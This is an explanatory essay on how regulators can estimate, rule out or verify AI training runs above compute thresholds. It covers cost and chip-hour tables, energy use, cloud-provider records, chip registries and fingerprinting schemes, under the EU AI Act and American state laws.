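Only the first kind of outside estimate is much use for models near the threshold, and it mostly depends on the developer's own published figures. An estimate from spending or power is enough for the largest models. Epoch AI's low values for GPT-4.5 (40,000 H100s for 90 days) give 6e25 FLOP even at 20% utilisation, the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical. That is six times the EU's threshold, but it would not show that the model passed 1e26, the figure that American laws use.

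Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based figure and comparing the two, although the guidelines require only one. The comparison would catch large errors, but independent estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when the reporting is honest. A developer that trained with 1.5e25 FLOP and declared 9e24 for one of the two figures could therefore pass the comparison.

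### What it costs to cross the line

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit rating performs about 1.4e18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching 1e25 takes about 7 million GPU-hours. The next table varies the price and utilisation. Its third row uses the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its worked examples. The last row combines 8-bit arithmetic, the top of the utilisation range in Erben and colleagues' study, and the lowest rental price SemiAnalysis found in 2025.

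| Assumptions | GPU-hours for 1e25 | Cost of 1e25 | GPU-hours for 1e26 | Cost of 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30%, $3 an hour | 9.4 million | $28 million | 94 million | $280 million |
| 16-bit, 40%, $2 an hour | 7.0 million | $14 million | 70 million | $140 million |
| 16-bit, 50%, $1.50 an hour | 5.6 million | $8 million | 56 million | $84 million |
| 8-bit, 60%, $1.30 an hour | 2.3 million | $3 million | 23 million | $30 million |

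Ruling out a run requires using the last row, because the developer might have been that efficient. The evidence also has to cover all the compute the developer could have used, including rented chips and compute paid for with credits, so OpenAI's cash spending, for example, would not be enough.

These conditions are strict, but outside evidence sometimes meets them. MiniMax spent $47.2 million on R&D compute in 2023, when renting an H100 cost about $3 an hour. At that price, 1e26 FLOP would have cost $70 million even in 8-bit at 60% utilisation, so MiniMax almost certainly didn't train a model with that much compute that year. But it could easily have afforded 1e25 FLOP.

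Chip counts work in the same way. Under the most favourable assumptions, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would need 48 days to perform 1e25 FLOP and 16 months to perform 1e26. Erben and colleagues think training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year.

Spending can't always establish whether a developer had to notify the Commission, as with MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02. The guidelines treat text-to-video models as potentially general-purpose, so the threshold could apply to it. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, which corresponds to roughly 2e24 to 2e25 FLOP at their conversion rate. The threshold falls within that range, and MiniMax's accounts don't show whether the model exceeded it.

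Evidence from buildings is even less useful at this scale. A 90-day run of 1e25 FLOP needs about 3,250 H100s and 4.7 MW of IT power, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings with no distinctive equipment visible. A run of 1e26 FLOP in the same time would need about 47 MW, close to the minimum at which satellite images become useful. Better estimates of cooling capacity wouldn't solve this, because a regulator would first have to find the building.

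A regulator can more easily rule out a training run above the threshold than prove that one took place. A developer with enough chips, money or electricity could have crossed the threshold, but it could also have used them to train ten smaller models or serve customers. The convincing cases all include evidence about the model itself, such as DeepSeek's published weights or the OpenAI staff's account of training GPT-4.5.

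A regulator can test how well a model performs even if its developer keeps it closed. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Test scores are only a rough guide to compute, but the developer only has to provide access to the model.

### Whether 1e25 is still the right number

A higher threshold would suit outside evidence better, and there are other reasons to want one. Erben and colleagues recommend 1e26 because the current threshold of 1e25 captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections for the number of models above 1e25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide for a regulator to plan staffing around.

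Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. By that projection, a threshold of 1e26 would also need raising soon.

The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among those priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change as of April, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

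The argument for lowering the threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Erben and colleagues accept this but would rather use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models than to track a fixed level of capability. Under the Act, the Commission can already designate a dangerous model on its own initiative, even if the model was trained with little compute.

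That route also gives outside evidence some legal weight. Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider, including compute, either in FLOP or as indicated by a combination of other variables such as estimated training cost, time and energy use. An electricity record can therefore support a designation, although it can't trigger the presumption at 1e25 FLOP by itself.

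### Thresholds in dollars

Some American bills added a cost threshold to the compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with similar compute and cost thresholds in June 2025. The governor signed it that December with agreed amendments that brought it closer to a California law that came after SB 1047 and is based partly on revenue.

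Changes in rental prices would have changed which models such a law covered. A 1e26 FLOP training run in 16-bit at 40% utilisation would have cost $210 million at 2023 prices, well above SB 1047's limit, but $91 million, below the limit, at the August 2025 price of $1.30 per GPU-hour. The law would have exempted more large models as rental prices fell, then covered some of them again when prices rose 30% in early 2026.

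Legislators who want to spare small companies may prefer a limit that tracks money, since they don't mean to regulate a university that can do 1e26 FLOP cheaply in 2030. But they would have to specify which cost counts. The earlier estimates for the Llama 3.1 405B training run ranged from $43 million to $170 million, so it could fall on either side of a $100 million limit depending on the cost used. SB 1047 dealt with this by specifying average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training. An outsider could look up such a price but would still need to know the chip-hours.

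### Who has to report what

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Failing to notify is itself grounds for a fine.

The first formal requests for information went out within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. It lists security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright as subjects of the requests, but not training compute, and says that more than 30 of the recipients had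 not published a summary of their training data.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. An implementing act in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool. Whistleblowers could reveal more about training compute than satellite images can, because many employees know roughly how many chips a run used and for how long.

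Given these powers, outside evidence only has to give the Commission a reason to ask whether a training run exceeded 1e25 FLOP, not prove that it did. Evidence that a developer has a cluster of 10,000 H100s is sufficient reason to ask.

The United States briefly had a broader reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 1e26 operations and clusters capable of 1e20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the main compute-based duties now come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models above 1e26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Covered developers have to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but they don't have to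 publish a model's operation count. In the EU, developers report the count to the Commission but don't have to make it public.

### What a cloud company can see

A developer that rents chips leaves records with the company that owns the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries that keep records, verify what customers report and, if necessary, cut off customers who break the rules. A cloud company already needs much of this information to bill customers and run its data centres. It knows who pays, which chips each customer uses and for how many hours, how those chips are connected, and how much power they draw.

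That would remove the largest errors in most of the estimates above. Suppose Meta had rented the chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Its 30.84 million H100-hours, at a utilisation of 20% to 60%, come to between 2.2e25 and 6.6e25 FLOP in 16-bit. The cloud company could tell that the hours were enough to pass the EU's threshold of 1e25 without looking at Meta's code or data. If it didn't know the number format, the upper end would be 1.3e26, and it couldn't rule out that the training run had also passed the American threshold.

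The purpose of those hours is much less clear. If thousands of chips on one very fast network are all busy for three months, the customer is probably training a model, because inference can run on smaller groups of chips in different places. But reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, and a customer might keep a large cluster for many separate experiments. The cloud company also can't tell from the bill whether two months of training produced one model or two. It might be able to find out by inspecting the customer's software, but customers pay for confidentiality, and some rent whole machines that the cloud company doesn't manage.

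One compute provider's records are also incomplete if a developer uses several providers or rents through an intermediary. No such records exist for developers that train in their own data centres, such as Google and Meta.

Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify any customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. They note that it's unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission authority to demand this or to obtain cloud records. The US Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024 under which American cloud companies would identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but the Biden administration left office without finalising them.

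### Registries, inspections and meters

Proposals for verifying international agreements go further, because a government may not trust another country's companies or regulators. Each would replace one guess in the outside estimates with a measurement.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. This would put an upper limit on what each owner could compute, which would mainly help to rule out training runs above that limit. The limit would be reliable only if the registry were complete, and smuggled chips would be missing from it. Site inspections could find some of those chips and would establish the type of chip at the site.

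Energy monitoring can also help establish how long the chips were working. A run of 1e25 FLOP on H100s uses about 10 GWh, excluding cooling. A 5 MW site would take about three months to use that much, so a meter there could rule out a run of that size over a shorter period. Colossus 1 uses 10 GWh in about two days, and a monthly reading would not show whether two days of its work went into a particular model. Even a run of 1e26 FLOP would account for only 16 to 21 days of the site's consumption.

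None of these measures identifies what the chips computed. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do that. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that those records account for the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. A registry is still necessary, because the method only works on chips that inspectors know about.

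The sample can be small. If an undeclared run used 2% of a country's chips and every chip involved kept a fingerprint, checking 150 random chips would find at least one of them with 95% probability:

**1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95**

The number of chips inspectors would need to check depends on the share of the fleet used in the run and hardly at all on the fleet's size. If a run of 1e25 FLOP used 3,250 chips in a fleet of a million, the share would be much smaller, about 0.3%, and inspectors would need to check about 920 chips for the same probability.

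The scheme depends on chips that record accurately even when their owner doesn't want them to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent layers, so that a failure in one doesn't defeat the others. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the hardware still needs research and testing, but governments could already set up whistleblower programmes.
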